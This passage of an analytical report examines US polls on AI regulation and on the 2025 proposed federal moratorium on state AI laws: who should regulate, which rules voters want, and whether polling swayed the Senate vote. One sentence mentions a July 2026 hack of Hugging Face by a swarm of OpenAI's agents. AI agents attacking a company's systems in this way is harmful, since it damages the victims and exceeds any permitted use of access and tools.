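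The main new proposal in Congress did include federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee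 this Summer* (2026).

The Tech Oversight Project, a group opposed to the draft, polled the two sponsors' districts in May, before the sponsors published the draft. Its *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district opposed his efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 58% opposed weakening the state's chatbot laws. Among 637 likely voters in Trahan's district, the figures were 63% and 71%. If the questions used the word "weaken", as the release does, they assumed an answer to the main question in dispute, whether the bill's federal rules would make up for the state laws it blocked. The release gives no result for a question that described those rules.

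## Does opposition to the ban mean support for AI regulation?

Most Americans, including majorities of both parties, want more regulation of AI, according to polls with direct questions about it. Some of these polls were run by universities with no stake in the moratorium. They are better evidence of support for regulation than opposition to the ban is, because a voter could oppose the ban for reasons unrelated to AI. Respondents had no settled preference for the states to do the regulating.

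### Why voters might have opposed the ban

Some voters surely opposed the ban because they wanted rules for AI. Others may have had no view on AI but believed Congress shouldn't overrule the states, or objected to putting a ten-year policy in a budget bill. Some disliked Trump or the whole bill and would have opposed almost anything in it. As far as the published results show, no pollster asked opponents for their reasons.

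The organisations that opposed the ban had mixed reasons too. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, quotes a letter from 17 Republican governors. The governors wrote that people would be at risk until basic rules on AI took effect, that the provision would strip states of their rights, and that Congress was "burying" it "without a thoughtful public debate". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the "constitutional role of state legislatures" and complained that no federal safeguards would replace the state ones.

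More Republicans opposed the ban than supported it, so dislike of Trump and his bill can't explain all of the opposition. The party splits don't show much else about motives. A Republican could have opposed the ban because they worried about chatbots or because they cared only about states' rights, and a Democrat because they worried about AI or just wanted the bill to fail.

Republicans and Democrats may not keep giving similar answers, either. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators around the start of 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that early AI policy was bipartisan partly because neither party had yet taken a clear side, and that cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over. Many voters in June 2025 may not have known their party's position on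 the moratorium.

### What polls on regulation found

*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the poll in April 2025, the month before the moratorium was proposed, so the fight over the bill can't have affected the answers. The 58% may be a little high because people tend to agree with statements. The question also didn't specify which level of government.

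The UMass researchers describe the parties as "of one mind". They found that party made no significant difference once they accounted for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. But ideology and party are so closely correlated that accounting for one removes much of the other's effect. The 12-point gap better shows how far apart Democrats and Republicans were.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested whether people still support AI regulation after reading arguments against it. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes its survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Respondents read a briefing on AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, banking and housing. They then read arguments for and against a proposal before giving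 their own view. Experts from both sides had checked the arguments.

The first proposal would require such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported the tests, compared with 81% in 2024. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats.

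This is the strongest evidence that people want rules even after hearing about the rules' possible downsides. The tests also concern the kind of software the moratorium called automated decision systems. But the respondents came from opt-in panels, and only 7.9% of those invited took part. They had also just read a briefing that most voters never see, so the 79% shows what people may conclude after some thought, which could differ from what the public already believed in June.

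The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used a better sample and a plainer question. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the research company SSRS interviewed 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, from a panel that recruits members at random. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said "too little".

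Annenberg surveyed most of the same people again in June and July. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% answered "too little" in the second survey, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The Center Square, a news service, reports a much lower figure from its poll of registered voters that June. Asked nearly the same question, 45% answered "too little", 23% "about the right amount" and 13% "too much".

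Those three shares add up to 81%, so about 19% presumably had no opinion, compared with 1% in Annenberg's survey. Excluding people with no opinion narrows the gap between the polls from 23 points to 13, with "too little" at 56% in The Center Square's poll and 69% in Annenberg's. Differences in the samples or question wording could explain the rest. In both polls, "too little" led "too much" by more than three to one.

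The two newest comparable polls are from October 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% overall wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure is close to Annenberg's.

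| Interviews | Survey | Respondents' position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | UMass Amherst | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| July–August 2025 | University of Maryland | Government should test decision-making AI before use | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
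| June–July 2026 | Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| To October 5, 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Government should regulate AI more strictly | – | 80% | 61% |
| October 2026 | Navigator | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |

Demand for AI regulation predates the proposed moratorium. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that 69% of adults already said in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said so by March 2026. The latest figures are weak evidence of opinion in 2025, because by autumn 2026 people had new reasons to worry, such as the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents.

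These polls also offer weak evidence about why people opposed the ban. If many Democrats had opposed it just to spite Trump, the parties should have been further apart on the ban than on regulation in general. In the Institute for Family Studies' June poll, Harris voters were 21 points more likely than Trump voters to oppose the ban. The party gap on regulation was 12 points in the UMass poll and 24 in Annenberg's first survey, so the ban doesn't look unusually partisan. The comparison is rough, since the polls grouped people differently and took place months apart.

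### Who should do the regulating

Support for AI regulation did not mean support for state regulation. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said state governments should, and 33% were not sure. The share choosing the states was 15% among both Democrats and Republicans.

The campaign group Public Citizen claims in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Echelon found such a margin in May 2025, 53% to 15%, but Annenberg found a margin of more than three to one in favour of the federal government.

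Both results can be right, because Echelon asked whom voters trusted and Annenberg asked who should lead. People can want the federal government to regulate AI and still expect it to do so badly. In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. A month later, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more doubtful of that ability than Republicans. Yet Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to lead, by 57% to 47%, in Annenberg's survey, which began on the same day as Pew's. Democrats were probably thinking of the Trump administration when Pew asked about ability, and of the federal government in general when Annenberg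 asked about leadership.

Opinion is more divided when polls offer more options. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Fox asked about each separately in May 2026, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states (Balara, 2026).

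The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, included a compromise option in a June 2026 poll of likely voters. Half chose the compromise, which would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and last groups is just as fair, and suggests that 66% would accept an end to state regulation, either now or once Congress acts.

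The half in the middle could have opposed the moratorium and also chosen TechNet's single national policy. But their answer is hard to reconcile with Tavern Research's November 2025 poll for Demand Progress, in which most voters wanted states to be able to add to a federal standard. Many people probably haven't decided what should happen to state laws after Congress acts.

### Which rules people want

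Neither of the June 2025 questions about the ban mentioned a particular state law. Someone could think Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination were a mistake and still think Colorado had the right to pass them. To find out whether voters like a law, a pollster has to describe it, as the Maryland researchers did with pre-use tests.

Opposition to the moratorium is even weaker evidence of support for pausing AI development or banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). People could oppose it simply because they wanted states to keep their powers, and most of the laws at stake dealt with existing uses of AI.

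When pollsters asked about stopping AI, responses depended heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, but this agree-or-disagree statement mentioned no tradeoff.

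Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). These are very different policies, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people wanted each. In the same poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China.

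### How firm were these opinions?

One of the poll sponsors said Americans "were unaware" of the moratorium. That's plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 51% of adults said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI, and far fewer than the remainder can have followed one provision of a budget bill. More than a quarter of voters in the institute's poll were not sure, and others were hearing of the ban for the first time, so many answers were probably first impressions.

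General attitudes to AI look more stable. Annenberg compared each person's answers in its two surveys, about four months apart, using a correlation that would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to others and 0 if the answers were unrelated. Opinions about AI's expected impact on the country were about as consistent as people's reports of how often they used AI, with correlations of 0.64 (among people who gave an opinion both times) and 0.66 respectively.

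People can hold a steady opinion without caring much about it. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But when Navigator Research asked people in December 2025 to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, only 7% included AI. By October 2026 that had risen to 21%, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. If AI ranked as low in June 2025, few senators had to fear losing their seats over the moratorium alone.

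### Did the polls influence the Senate?

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of polling on the 99 to 1 vote. Eichen and colleagues point out that the vote matched public opinion, but they leave open what motivated the senators.

Opponents used the polls. Common Sense Media cited its results in its petition to the Senate, and Poynter (2025) mentioned them on June 20 as a sign of popular support for regulation. Senators were hearing from many other people at the same time. Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had written to object, as had the 17 Republican governors. Demand Progress (2025) says its campaigns led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress, and it helped run another campaign to track how members voted.

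Governors and attorneys general probably influenced Republican senators more than a poll sponsored by a children's advocacy group did. They are allies in the senators' home states, and they could name the state laws they stood to lose. The polls may still have made it easier for senators to side with them by showing that Republican voters wouldn't mind.

Events in the last two days before the vote also suggest that polling does not explain the result. None of the three polls had tested the five-year compromise that Blackburn accepted and then abandoned, and opponents were attacking its text within a day. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), released on June 30, said it "fixes nothing". Once Blackburn had left, even the provision's supporters had little to gain from going on record for a measure that was going to lose, so the 99 votes against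 it greatly overstate how many senators the opponents had persuaded, by polls or any other means.
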